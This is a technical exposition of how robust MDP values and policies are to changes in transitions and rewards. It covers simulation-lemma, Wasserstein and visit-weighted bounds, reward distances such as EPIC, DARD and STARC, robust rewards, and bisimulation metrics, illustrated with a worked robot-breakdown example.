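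Even a tight bound can be useless for a particular policy. At γ = 0.99, always choosing Fast has a nominal value of 50.3, so subtracting the tight bound of 83.2 gives a negative lower bound, which is no useful guarantee. In the worst MDP within TV 0.05, Fast is still worth 14.4. It loses less than the tight bound because it already breaks the robot sometimes in the nominal MDP. Finding the 14.4 requires computing the worst case for the policy itself.

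### Planning in the wrong MDP

Both bounds concern a single policy. An engineer may also want to know how much better some other policy would have done. Suppose they find the policy π that is optimal in the nominal MDP and run it in M′, where a different policy π′ is optimal. Write V(π) and V′(π) for the values of π in M and M′ from the same starting state. Then

V′(π′) − V′(π) = [V′(π′) − V(π′)] + [V(π′) − V(π)] + [V(π) − V′(π)]

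Each outer bracket is the difference in one policy's value between the two MDPs, so it is at most B, where B is either of the bounds above. The middle bracket is never positive, because π is optimal in M. Planning in the wrong MDP therefore loses at most 2B in value. If the engineer's policy is only within η of optimal in M, the loss is at most 2B + η.

The loss reaches 2B only if the chosen policy's value is too high in the nominal MDP and the better policy's value is too low, each by the full B. Suppose an agent has a start state, a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a bad state that gives no reward. In the start state, action X gives a reward of 0.45 and action Y gives slightly more than 0. Each action leaves the agent in the start state with probability 0.95. Otherwise, X leads to the bad state and Y to the good one in the nominal MDP, and these destinations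 are swapped in the perturbed MDP. The total variation distance between the nominal and perturbed transition rows is therefore 0.05 for each action. With γ = 0.9, both actions are worth about 3.10 in the nominal MDP, and the agent chooses Y because its small reward makes it slightly better. In the perturbed MDP, X is worth 6.21 and Y almost nothing, so the agent loses about 6.21, which is twice the tight bound.

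Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, built an example with this structure for processes that end after a fixed number of steps. They had also arrived at twice the tight bound for exact rewards before Lobel and Parr published theirs. They worked backwards from the end of the process and asked how fast an error in value can grow. In the discounted case, their recursion becomes

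Δ ≤ γτ/(1 − γ) + γ(1 − τ)Δ

The simulation lemma does not include the factor 1 − τ. The misplaced probability, τ, contributes the maximum loss of value once, and only the remaining probability, 1 − τ, carries the gap Δ forward. Solving for Δ gives the tight bound.

Doubling makes the bound uninformative sooner. At γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.05, twice the tight bound is 166, but no policy can lose more than 100. Mastin and Jaillet show that their example attains the undiscounted bound for processes of up to (1 − τ)/τ steps, which is 19 when τ = 0.05. They expect such worst cases to be rare in practice, because the model has to be wrong in the most harmful direction at every step.

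### When probability moves only a short way

The TV bounds assume that any misplaced probability could land in the worst state. For the robot arm that always stops 1 cm to the left of where it should, τ is 1, so at γ = 0.9 the tight bound is 9 out of a possible 10, even though the arm may perform almost as well as before.

A short move is harmless only if nearby states have similar values. Suppose a cart earns 1 per step while it is on a table and nothing after it falls off. Near the edge, a displacement of 1 cm can cost the whole future. A bound based on the Wasserstein distance therefore needs a limit on how steeply value can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

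|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for all states x and y

If f has Lipschitz constant L, moving probability m over a distance d changes the average of f by at most L · m · d. So if the rows P and P′ are at Wasserstein distance W, the averages of f under them differ by at most L · W. Taking f to be the nominal value function gives a Wasserstein bound for the middle step of the simulation lemma.

Nobody knows the steepness of the value function before solving the MDP, but two conditions on the MDP limit it. Rewards must have a Lipschitz constant L_r, so that the same action earns similar rewards in nearby states. Transitions must have a Lipschitz constant L_P, meaning that

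W( P(· | x, a), P(· | y, a) ) ≤ L_P · d(x, y)

If two copies of the system start 1 cm apart and take the same action, their next-state distributions are at most L_P cm apart. Now let L_V be the Lipschitz constant of the optimal value function. For any given action, the immediate rewards at x and y differ by at most L_r d(x, y), and the discounted future values by at most γ L_P L_V d(x, y). Since this holds for every action, it also holds for the best ones, and so

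L_V ≤ L_r + γ L_P L_V, which gives L_V ≤ L_r/(1 − γL_P)

The last step requires γL_P < 1. An unstable system can have L_P above 1, because small differences in position grow at each step. The bound still holds as long as discounting shrinks these differences faster than the system enlarges them.

Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity*, set out the resulting bounds, some of which go back to earlier work. If every row of M′ is within Wasserstein distance δ of the nominal one, and one of the two MDPs satisfies the Lipschitz conditions, the optimal values differ by at most

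ε/(1 − γ) + γ L_r δ/[(1 − γ)(1 − γL_P)]

The arm example shows how much tighter this bound can be than the TV bound. The arm's state is its position x in centimetres from a target, between −10 and 10, and its reward is 1 − 0.1|x|. At each step the arm moves halfway to the target. Then L_r = 0.1, L_P = 0.5 and, for γ = 0.9, L_V is at most 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.18. If the real arm always lands 1 cm too far left, the bound is 0.9 · (0.1/0.55) · 1/0.1 ≈ 1.64. An arm that starts on the target drifts towards a position 2 cm to the left of it, and its discounted loss is 1.64, equal to the bound. The TV bound for the same fault is 9.

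Losses from planning in the wrong MDP need more care. The argument about steepness compares the same action at x and y, but a policy may push left at one point and right at the next. In the MDP for which the policy is optimal, this does no harm, because its value there is the optimal value. In any other MDP, its value can jump where the action switches. It therefore matters which of the two MDPs satisfies the Lipschitz conditions. If it is the nominal MDP, where the engineer planned, Zhou, Song and Yüksel bound the loss by

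2ε/(1 − γ) + 2γ L_V δ/(1 − γ)

This is again twice the bound on the change in value. If only the real MDP is known to satisfy the conditions, both terms are multiplied by another 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. The better bound is also more practical, since an engineer can check the Lipschitz constants of a model they built but not those of a system they don't fully know.

An engineer could also plan for the worst case from the start, by choosing the policy with the highest robust value over a Wasserstein ball. Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the difference between the values of robust and non-robust Markov decision problems*, bound how pessimistic this is. They compare the best robust value with the best value in the true MDP, which must lie somewhere in the ball. If the true transitions satisfy γL_P < 1, with L_P now covering changes in the action too, the robust value is lower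 by at most

2 L_r δ (1 + γ)/[(1 − γ)(1 − γL_P)]

The bound includes a factor of 2 because the true row and the worst row may lie on opposite sides of the ball's centre. This factor disappears if the ball is centred on the true row. The factor 1 + γ appears because rewards in Neufeld and Sester's model may also depend on the next state. The bound is linear in the radius and does not depend on the dimension of the state space. Neufeld and Sester prove it by tracking how steep the value function can become with each pass of the Bellman equation.

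The robust policy's value in the true MDP is at least its robust value, so the same expression bounds the loss from caution. This bound matches the one for planning in the nominal MDP, except that it has a factor of 1 + γ instead of γ. The bounds therefore do not show that the robust policy performs better, but robust planning does guarantee a minimum value for the policy.

Neufeld and Sester illustrate the result with a betting game. An agent tosses ten coins at each step and may bet 1 dollar on whether the next toss will show more heads or fewer than the last, with a discount factor of 0.45. The next toss doesn't depend on the last one, so L_P = 0. With L_r = 1 and a ball centred on fair coins, the bound is 1.45/0.55 = 2.64 dollars times the radius, measured in heads. After a toss with five heads, the game is worth 0.38 dollars with fair coins, and the agent can guarantee 0 by never betting,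 so the loss from that state is at most 0.38 dollars. The bound is larger than this once the radius exceeds 0.15 heads.

### Sensitivity to small changes

A worst-case bound allows for the most harmful change of a given size. An engineer may instead have a particular change in mind, such as a rare event missing from the model. Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019), in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, studied this problem because transport planners have little data on unlikely events and often leave them out of their models, even though these events can be expensive.

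Kern and colleagues replace the transition function P with the mixture (1 − R)P + RQ. This is contamination with a known Q, for example one that sends a truck to a state that P never reaches. They define a derivative of the optimal value in the direction from P to Q, so that for small R

change in optimal value ≈ R × derivative

If the estimated change is negligible, the engineer can leave the event out of the model. If not, it may be worth extending the model and collecting data on the event. The approximation holds uniformly over suitable sets of Q, so the engineer can compare many candidate events at once.

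Kern and colleagues work with a finite number of steps, but the same idea applies to the robot example with discounting. The value of Fast is 1/(0.1 + 0.9b), where b is the breakdown rate, and its slope at b = 0.01 is −75.8. An extra breakdown probability of 0.001 lowers the value by about 0.076. The simulation lemma gives a slope of magnitude γ/(1 − γ)² = 90, the steepest possible for any MDP with this discount factor.

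They also separate two cases, depending on whether the agent keeps its old policy after the change or switches to the new optimum. In the robot example, the two cases give the same value for tiny changes, because Fast stays optimal, but different values for larger ones. At b = 0.06, the slope gives a predicted value of 5.39, while the true value is 6.49 if the operator keeps choosing Fast and 8 if the operator switches to Careful.

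The linear estimate is too pessimistic here, but it can also be too optimistic. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 in Working and never breaks there, and a change to the model adds a Backup state with the same reward. With probability R the robot moves from Working to Backup, and with probability R it moves from Backup to Broken. The derivative of Working's value at R = 0 is zero, because moving to Backup does not itself reduce the reward and the nominal robot is never in Backup, where it could break. But at R = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the value of Working falls from 10 to 9.04. So while a derivative is useful for deciding which events deserve attention, a guarantee requires a bound on the whole change.

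### Weighting errors by the policy's visits

The bounds based on a maximum row distance treat an error in a state that the policy hardly ever visits like an error in one that it visits all the time. The proof of the simulation lemma contains a more precise result. Let e(s) be the error that arises at state s in a single step:

e(s) = r − r′ + γ Σ (P(s′) − P′(s′)) V(s′)

The gap G(s) = V(s) − V′(s) then satisfies

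G(s) = e(s) + γ Σ P′(s′) G(s′)

This is the Bellman equation of M′ with e in place of the reward. The gap in value is therefore the expected total discounted error that the policy accumulates in M′, which equals the sum over states of e(s) times the expected discounted number of visits to s.

For Fast, the one-step error at Working is 0.9 · 0.05 · 9.17 = 0.413, and the error at Broken is zero. In the perturbed MDP, the discounted number of visits to Working is 6.49. Multiplying the error at Working by this number gives 2.68, which is exactly the value Fast loses.

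An exact calculation needs full knowledge of both MDPs. If only the TV of each row is known, replacing the spread of values by its maximum gives

|V − V′| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × Σ (visits to s) × (TV of the row at s)

With the same visits, this is 0.9/0.1 · 6.49 · 0.05 = 2.92 for Fast, which is below the tight bound of 3.10. The two MDPs can also swap roles, so an engineer who can only run the nominal MDP can count visits there, which gives 4.13.

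Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, use such a bound for world models, which are learned simulators in which an agent can practise. By applying the simulation lemma twice, they show that planning in the world model costs at most

2γ/(1 − γ)² × (average TV under π + average TV under π′)

Here π is optimal in the world model, π′ is optimal in reality, and each average is over the states and actions that its policy would visit in the world model. The model also has to be accurate for the states and actions that π′ would visit, or the agent may never discover that π′ is better. Limiting the spread of values, as in the proof above, would remove the leading factor of 2.

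Rigter and colleagues train the model before anyone has specified a reward, so they know neither policy. They replace both with an exploration policy that seeks out the largest model errors, since no other policy can have a higher average error. This bound can be much looser, but it holds for every reward function. Their algorithm, WAKER, collects more data in environments where it estimates this error to be large. In their tests on simulated control tasks, the policies it produced were more robust than those from several baseline methods.

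Visit-weighted bounds also show why a simulator with a tiny average error can be dangerous. Developers measure average error on recorded data, but the policy they train may go where the records seldom do. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, express the mismatch as a coverage constant κ. It is the smallest number such that no policy of interest visits any state and action more than κ times as often as their share of the data, with visits discounted as before. The error in any such policy's value is then at most

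γ/(1 − γ) × κ × (average TV on the data)

Suppose a simulator gives Fast a breakdown rate of 0.01 when the real rate is 0.06, and is otherwise exact. If Fast accounts for 1% of the recorded steps, the average TV is only 0.0005. But a policy that always chooses Fast makes 6.49 discounted visits to that row, so κ is at least 649. With κ = 649, the bound is 2.92, the same as before. If the records contain no steps with Fast, κ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

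Dann and colleagues also give a Wasserstein version, in which a Lipschitz constant for the policy's value in the simulator replaces 1/(1 − γ). Their theorem assumes that the expected value of the next state changes smoothly, but the proof relies on the value function itself being Lipschitz. This condition is hard to satisfy for every policy of interest, including those that switch abruptly between actions.

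A bound also follows from the KL divergence, which developers commonly minimise when they fit a simulator to data. This bound uses Pinsker's inequality, which is loose for rare outcomes. For the robot, the bound on the loss of value is 12.4, more than the largest possible value of 10.

To find policies whose value a simulator gets wrong, Dann and colleagues define an "Error-MDP" with the real system's states, actions and transitions. Its reward is the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated next-state distributions, so an agent that maximises it seeks out the simulator's errors. If L bounds the Lipschitz constant of every policy's value in the simulator, the simulator's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most γL times the optimal value of the Error-MDP. Developers can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for places where the simulator is inaccurate,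 and collect more data there. In experiments on continuous control tasks, the method cut prediction error in the regions relevant to the policies by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

Dann and colleagues describe the two problems as equivalent, but their theorem only bounds one by the other. They show the difference in another example, where a simulator of a room leaves out the static on a television. The simulator predicts every policy's value correctly because the static doesn't affect any reward. But its rows are far from the real ones, so an agent in the Error-MDP could earn a high reward by watching the television.

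## Measuring changes in rewards

Suppose now that the transitions stay fixed and only the rewards change. The simplest distance between two reward functions is the largest difference over all states and actions:

d(r, r′) = max over s, a of |r(s, a) − r′(s, a)|

This distance is the ε of the simulation lemma, so no policy's value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). However, it is a poor guide to whether the best choice changes. Adding 5 to each of the robot's rewards, including those in Broken, gives a distance of 5 and raises the value of every policy by 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so no decision changes. Cutting the reward for Fast by 0.13 gives a distance of only 0.13, but it lowers the value of always choosing Fast to 0.87/0.109 = 7.98, which makes Careful, at 8, the better choice.

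Two reward functions can be arbitrarily close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward function and its negative, both multiplied by a tiny positive number.

The largest difference is still the right distance for a guarantee about value. It also limits the value lost through a wrong decision to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2.6 for an error of 0.13. An operator who switches to Careful because of that error loses 1.17. But to check whether a decision stays optimal, an engineer needs a distance that excludes changes with no effect on which decision is best.

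### Changes that preserve the optimal policy

Positive scaling and constant shifts keep the best policy, because they change every policy's value by the same factor or the same amount.

Adding a constant to every reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if the constant applies at every step forever. If the process stops when the robot breaks, only a working robot receives a bonus of 5 per step. Fast is then worth 6/0.109 = 55.0 and Careful 5.8/0.1 = 58, so the operator should switch to Careful. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of this problem in rewards written by language models, where repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes.

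A less obvious change is potential shaping. Let the reward r(s, a, s′) depend on the next state too, give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and set

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the added terms sum to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), so the value of every policy from s₀ shifts by that amount. With a potential of 10 for Working and 0 for Broken, always choosing Fast is worth −0.83 and always choosing Careful is worth −2, each 10 less than before. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which every state has potential −c/(1 − γ).

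Designers use shaping to give a learner earlier feedback. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping always preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that for any other kind of added reward, some combination of original rewards and transitions makes all the old optimal policies suboptimal.

When the transitions are known, the rewards can change in one more way without affecting how policies rank. Suppose Fast gives a reward of 0 if the robot survives and 100 if it breaks. The average reward is still 0.01 · 100 = 1, so every policy keeps its value. Skalse and colleagues call this redistribution over next states. They rely on a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and redistribution.

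Redistributing the reward is harmless only while the transitions stay the same. If the true breakdown rate is 0.005, the redistributed reward for Fast averages 0.5, and Fast is worth 4.78, well below Careful. With the original reward, Fast would be worth 9.57.

### EPIC

The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) by Gleave and colleagues ignores scaling, constant shifts and shaping, and makes no use of the transition probabilities. Its first step removes any shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward on leaving s when the action and the next state are both drawn at random from fixed distributions, and let m̄ be the average of m over states. The standardised reward is

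C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

Raising the potential of s lowers both the reward for leaving s and m(s), and the two effects cancel. The effects at s′ also cancel, and the last term cancels constant shifts. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised reward functions, which does not depend on their scale, over a chosen distribution of transitions called the coverage distribution. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones.

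Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which is the value an agent loses under the true reward r by following a policy that is optimal for r′ instead:

regret ≤ 16K ‖r‖₂ · EPIC(r, r′)/(1 − γ)

Here ‖r‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards. K is the largest ratio, over all transitions and time steps, of a transition's probability under either optimal policy to its probability under the coverage distribution. The bound applies to any transition probabilities with a finite K, including those of an environment the designer has never seen, which makes EPIC attractive for robustness.

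However, the bound on regret is loose. For the cut of 0.13, with equal weight on all eight combinations of state, action and next state, the EPIC distance is only 0.054 and K is 8. The bound is then more than 40, although no policy has a value above 10.

Two reward functions can also have a small EPIC distance but favor opposite decisions. For most of the eight transitions, the comparison is between landing in Working and landing in Broken, and the two reward functions agree on that. But the operator can't freely choose where the robot lands. The operator can only choose between Fast and Careful, and the reward functions disagree on which is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, EPIC does not bound regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, because ‖r‖₂ can be large when that gap is tiny.

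### Distances that use the transitions

EPIC also evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function has never seen such an event and may return anything. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw next states from a model of the environment. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps EPIC's second step and replaces the first with

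C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γr(s′, A, S″) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S′, A, S″) ]

where A is a random action, S′ a possible successor of s, and S″ a possible successor of s′.

One experiment compared EPIC and DARD on a task of steering through bouncing balls. One reward function matched a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returned noise on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD, and agents trained on it did as well as those trained on the shaped reward. In a robot-arm task, a reward learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), but the resulting policy scored 33, against 82 for the regression reward. The DARD distances, 0.064 for preferences and 0.050 for regression, gave the correct order but reflected little of the large gap in scores.

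DARD becomes sensitive to noise when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as in robotics with short time steps. Its last term can still involve impossible transitions, because S″ follows s′ and need not be reachable from S′. Skalse and colleagues use this to construct two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions but have a positive DARD distance. Wulfe and colleagues give no bound on regret.

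Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), the family of distances that Skalse and colleagues propose, removes redistribution as well. One way to compute such a distance has three steps:

1. Fix any policy π, compute its value V under the reward in question, and replace the reward by c(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) ] − V(s), where S′ follows the true transitions.
2. Divide c by its overall size, for example the square root of its summed squares, unless it is zero everywhere.
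3. Take the distance between the two results.

For the robot, let π always choose Fast. Then c is 0 for Fast and for both actions in Broken, and 0.8 − 0.1 · 9.17 = −0.117 for Careful. After the cut of 0.13, c for Careful is +0.002. Dividing each c by its size turns these two values into −1 and +1, which are 2 apart. Halving the distance, so that it ranges from 0 to 1, gives the maximum of 1.

| Change to the robot's rewards | Largest difference | EPIC | STARC | Best action |
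|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 everywhere | 5 | 0 | 0 | Fast |
| Shape with potential 10 for Working | 10 | 0 | 0 | Fast |
| Fast pays 100 on breaking, otherwise 0 | 99 | 0.68 | 0 | Fast |
| Cut Fast by 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.049 | 0 | Fast |
| Cut Fast by 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.054 | 1 | Careful |

The jump between the last two rows reflects the change in relative regret. Only one decision matters here, and the cut of 0.13 reverses it, so the operator loses the whole gap between the best and worst policies, which is only 1.17. An engineer who cares more about lost value than lost share may find that the STARC distance overstates the harm near a tie.

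Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds on the return lost under r when r′ is used to choose between policies. If r′ ranks one policy at least as high as another, choosing it loses at most a constant U times this gap times the distance. For some pair of policies ranked this way, the loss is at least a constant L times the gap times the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low relative regret, and any two pseudometrics that satisfy both bounds agree up to constant factors.

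Those factors can matter in practice. In random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions, the researchers compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance. Replacing squares with absolute values in the last two steps of the STARC distance raised its correlation to 0.873.

STARC's precision depends on knowing the transitions. The pair in the third row of the table has a STARC distance of zero only when the breakdown rate is exactly 0.01, and a shift of half a percentage point in that rate reverses the decision. The EPIC distance for the same pair is 0.68. EPIC therefore suits a guarantee that must hold under new transitions, while STARC is more precise within one known environment.

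### Estimating the distances from data

In large environments, engineers have to estimate these distances from samples, and the estimates can be far off. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance, without the halving, on a simulated robot arm. They got 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, which should have been at distance 0, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, which should have been at 2. The estimates still ranked five reward functions correctly, so they could help someone pick the best candidate, but they were too inaccurate for setting a radius.

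Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, studied what happens when the data contain few of the possible transitions. They took reward functions on eight states, all made by shaping one constant reward with potentials of at most 20, so EPIC's standardised reward should be the same for all of them. It was the same with complete data, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with 33% of transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

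Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds four averages to the standardised reward. These are chosen so that leftover potentials cancel using mostly transitions in the data. They prove an upper bound on the remaining shaping error that is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. However, they divide the error by the number of terms in each formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD, so the theorem allows both the same absolute error.

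The experiments are better evidence. Nyanhongo and colleagues used each distance to identify which agent a reward function belonged to, in 28 combinations of task and reward type. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of these combinations and than DARD in 24, though often by only a few percentage points. This shows that SRRD can be used to identify related rewards, but the experiments did not measure regret.

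Even a perfect distance estimate only compares a reward function with a reference, and the reference may be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark for methods in which language models write and revise reward functions, gives an example. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped while facing backwards scored about as well. A learned reward at distance zero from this reference would encourage the same behaviour.

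Two rewards at distance zero can also differ in how easy they are to learn from. In the bouncing-balls test, agents trained on a shaped reward scored 12.0 under the true reward, while agents trained on the true reward scored 9.6. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that even adding a constant to the potential can speed up learning without changing the optimal policy.

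### Guarding against a set of rewards

An engineer who doesn't trust the rewards can plan for the worst reward function in an uncertainty set. This is easier than planning for the worst transitions because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. The value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward times the expected discounted number of visits.

If every reward may be wrong by up to ε, the worst case lowers all of them by ε, and every policy loses exactly ε/(1 − γ). The ranking of policies stays the same, so the nominal optimal policy is also the robust one. The two can differ only if some rewards are less certain than others. If the reward for Fast may be 0.2 too high while all other rewards are exact, the worst-case value of Fast is 0.8/0.109 = 7.34, and Careful is better.

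A budget shared between the actions at a state has another effect. Suppose the errors e(a) at Working must satisfy √(Σ e(a)²) ≤ ε. A policy that picks action a with probability π(a) then loses at most

ε √(Σ π(a)²)

per step, and the worst errors are proportional to −π(a). The loss is ε if the operator always picks the same action, but only 0.71ε for a fair coin toss, because the adversary has to split its budget. With ε = 0.5 and exact rewards in Broken, always choosing Fast guarantees 4.59 and always choosing Careful guarantees 3. Choosing Fast 61% of the time guarantees 5.31.

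Reinforcement learning practitioners already subtract such penalties from the reward to keep policies from becoming too deterministic, a practice called regularisation. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that planning for the worst rewards in a set gives the same values as planning for the nominal rewards minus a penalty on the policy, and that the shape of the set determines the penalty. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) starts with a penalty and derives the adversarial reward changes it guards against. An engineer can therefore infer from a penalty which reward errors the policy can withstand.

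With a penalty, the scale of the rewards matters. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) applies the claim that scaling is harmless only to learning without regularisation. Halving all the robot's rewards while keeping ε at 0.5 lowers the best share of Fast from 61% to about 57%. EPIC and STARC would still assign a distance of zero between the original and halved reward functions.

Grand-Clément shows that if only the rewards are uncertain, the problem usually remains tractable however the uncertainty set links them across states, because a policy's return is linear in the rewards. The problem can be written as a linear program if the set is a finite list of reward functions or is defined by linear inequalities. The optimal policy may have to randomise, and it may depend on the starting state.

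The return an agent can guarantee also depends on whether it sees its rewards. Suppose that in a single state, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which. Choosing between them with equal probability at every step guarantees an expected return of 0.5/(1 − γ), or 5 at γ = 0.9. An agent that sees its first reward knows which action to repeat, so it can expect 0.5 + γ/(1 − γ), or 9.5. This advantage disappears if the set also contains all mixtures of the two reward functions, because the adversary can then make both actions give 0.5.

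### When rewards and transitions are both uncertain

The problem gets harder when rewards depend on the next state and the transitions are uncertain too. The expected reward for an action is then a sum of products of two unknowns, a probability and a reward. Suppose an outcome has probability 0 and reward 0 in one model, and probability 1 and reward 1 in another, while the only other outcome always has reward 0. Averaging the two models gives an expected reward of 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, but the average of their expected rewards is 0.5. Because these two averages can now differ, the methods for convex sets fail.

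Grand-Clément proves that even computing the robust value of one given policy can then be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The proof, which Grand-Clément found with ChatGPT, encodes a network of points in a single decision. The adversary chooses the probability of moving to each point, and the uncertainty set fixes the reward for arriving there at minus the total probability of moving to the points connected to it. The worst expected reward is −1 + 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another. Computing the robust value therefore reveals ω, which is known to be NP-hard to find.

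Either of two conditions avoids this difficulty. The first is that rewards do not depend on the next state, as in the robot's original table, and the set is convex and treats each state separately. The second is that, for each state and action, the rewards and the transition row vary independently of each other and of those for every other state and action. When rewards are fixed, an analyst can usually meet the first condition by replacing each reward with its average over next states. When rewards are uncertain, this substitution can fail because the average contains the product of probability and reward.

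### Weighing reward errors against transition errors

A single distance for both kinds of change has to set an exchange rate between them. One natural form is

d(M, M′) = max over s, a of { |r(s, a) − r′(s, a)| + w · TV(s, a) }

where TV(s, a) is the TV between the two rows. The proof of the simulation lemma suggests the weight w, since it charges at most ε per step for a reward error and γτ/(1 − γ) for a transition error. Setting w = γ/(1 − γ) puts both on the same scale, and no policy's value then changes by more than d/(1 − γ).

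The weight is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, so transition errors matter more relative to reward errors as the agent looks further ahead.

Suppose only the reward and transition row for Fast can change, and the radius is 0.05. With w = 9, using the whole radius on the reward lowers the value of always choosing Fast to 8.72, and using it on the breakdown rate lowers the value to 8.77. With w = 1, the breakdown rate can rise to 0.06 within the same radius, which lowers the value to 6.49. A poorly chosen weight therefore makes the guarantee depend almost entirely on one kind of error.

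Using the actual spread of nominal values instead of the widest possible one, as in the simulation lemma, lowers w to 8.26 for the robot. The weight has the units of reward, so w must be 100 times as large if rewards run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. If the Wasserstein distance replaces TV, the weight is γL_V, where L_V limits how steeply value changes between states. For the robot arm that moves halfway to its target, this weight is about 0.16 units of reward per centimetre. Bisimulation metrics apply a similar weighting when they compare individual states.

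EPIC and STARC distances cannot be terms in this sum. They discard the scale of the rewards, so no fixed weight can convert them into lost value.

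## Comparing processes whose states do not correspond

The transition distances described earlier compare rows entry by entry, so both MDPs must have the same states under the same names. Swapping only the labels Working and Broken changes the row for Careful in the state called Working from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a TV of 1, although the robot is as reliable as before. If one MDP splits Working into Fresh and Worn, TV is undefined.

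An analyst can sometimes repair the mismatch by hand. Trying every matching of states will undo a renaming, but 10 states have 3.6 million matchings. The analyst can insert an added state into the nominal MDP as a state that nothing leads to, if they can say what its nominal rewards and transition rows would have been. Merging Fresh and Worn back into Working introduces an error unless the two behave identically. A more general approach ignores names and compares states by what can happen to an agent that starts in them.

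### States that behave identically

Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. The definition refers to itself, but a computer can find the groups by starting with all states in one group and repeatedly splitting any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their probabilities of reaching some group. The idea comes from the theory of concurrent processes, and researchers brought it to MDPs to shrink models that were too large to solve.

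Suppose Fast breaks a robot with probability 0.01, whether it is Fresh or Worn, and turns a Fresh robot into a Worn one with probability 0.1. The first pass separates Broken from the other two states because its rewards differ. Fresh and Worn each reach the group {Fresh, Worn} with probability 0.99 and Broken with probability 0.01, so later passes do not split them. Merging Fresh and Worn gives back the original robot.

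Ferns, Panangaden and Precup point out in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004) that this test is fragile. Fresh and Worn stop being bisimilar if Worn's breakdown rate is 0.0101, just as they would if it were 0.5. Rates estimated from data almost never agree exactly, so the test would separate nearly every pair of states. In the paper's example, two states lead to a rewarding state with slightly different probabilities, and they fail the test however small the reward is, even though their values are almost equal.

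### A distance between states

Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a bisimulation metric, which is a distance d that satisfies

d(s, t) = max over a of { c_R |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T W_d( P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a) ) }

W_d is the Wasserstein distance with d itself as the distance between states. Two states are therefore close if, under every action, they give similar rewards and lead to states that are also close. The weights c_R and c_T are positive and sum to at most 1, which keeps every distance between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range. The usual choice is c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ.

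Since d appears on both sides, a computer starts with all distances at zero and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. For the original robot, the only unknown is the distance x between Working and Broken. Under Fast, the rewards differ by 1, and turning the row (0.99, 0.01) into (0, 1) means moving 0.99 of the probability over a distance x. Under Careful, the rewards differ by 0.8, and all the probability has to move. With γ = 0.9,

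x = max { 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.99x, 0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9x }

The first three passes give 0.1, 0.189 and 0.268, and Fast attains the maximum each time. The sequence increases towards a limit of 0.1/0.109 ≈ 0.917. The error after n passes is at most 0.9ⁿ, so 44 passes are enough to bring it below 0.01.

Ferns and colleagues prove that d is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, so d is a pseudometric. They also prove that if c_T is at least γ, the optimal values satisfy

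c_R |V⋆(s) − V⋆(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

For the robot, the bound on the difference in value is 0.917/0.1 = 9.17, which is exactly the difference between Working and Broken.

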